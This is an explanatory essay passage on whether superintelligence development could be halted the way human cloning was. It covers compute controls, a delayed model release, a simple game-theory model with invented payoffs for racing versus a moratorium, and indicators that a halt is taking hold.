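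### What makes AI easier to stop

AI is easier to control than cloning in a few respects. Any competent fertility clinic could implant a cloned embryo, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they need vast numbers of expensive chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares these chips to the nuclear materials that great powers keep from terrorists. It calls a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan", and expects countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to seize dominance. So even people who doubt that companies will stop voluntarily think governments could use the hardware to restrain them.

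Because there are few producers, a few decisions can also change a lot. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). It released the model about a month later. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back a product at a time of public alarm, but OpenAI had already built the model.

Opponents of superintelligence can also appeal to self-preservation. Someone who cloned a baby would not have suffered from the baby's defects, so opponents of cloning had to appeal to conscience or threaten punishment. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its makers and the politicians who had encouraged them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model of rival superpowers to argue that a moratorium is not necessarily contrary to a country's self-interest.

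A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this could be true. Suppose two equally capable countries each value winning the race to superintelligence at 10, losing it at −10, a catastrophe at −100 and a world without superintelligence at 0. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whether one country takes part or both. A country that raced alone could expect

10(1 − p) − 100p

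This is negative if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Above that level, neither country would want to build superintelligence if it were sure the other had stopped. But a country that expected the other to continue would race too, because it would face the same danger either way and might win. Above 9%, inspections could therefore be enough to sustain an agreement, since each country mainly needs reassurance that the other has stopped. Below 9%, each would be tempted to cheat even if the other kept its promise, so an agreement would also need penalties.

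Leaders act on the risk they believe exists. Two governments that believed the risk was 1% would race to build superintelligence even if it were actually 30%.

### Signs to watch for

Several developments would suggest that AI was following the path of cloning:

- A frontier company gives up training a model it could afford to train, and its rivals don't train one like it.
- The United States and China let inspectors check each other's largest data centres.
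- A regulator stops a training run under a rule that the company could have applied beforehand.
- Leading researchers refuse to work with colleagues who try to automate AI research fully, as they would refuse to work with someone cloning a baby.
- Customers move from general models to narrow ones because the narrow ones do their work as well.

Other developments would make a later ban much harder to enforce. A government might start a military programme to build superintelligence, or a small laboratory might match the best models using a few ordinary servers. Companies might also hand most of their research to AI before any law covered the practice.

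Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013 but have not tried to start a pregnancy with one. The closest equivalent for superintelligence would be a company that had everything it needed to build one and did not do so for years. New petitions and polls would be weaker evidence that superintelligence could be stopped in the same way, because public opposition alone cannot explain the lack of human clones.
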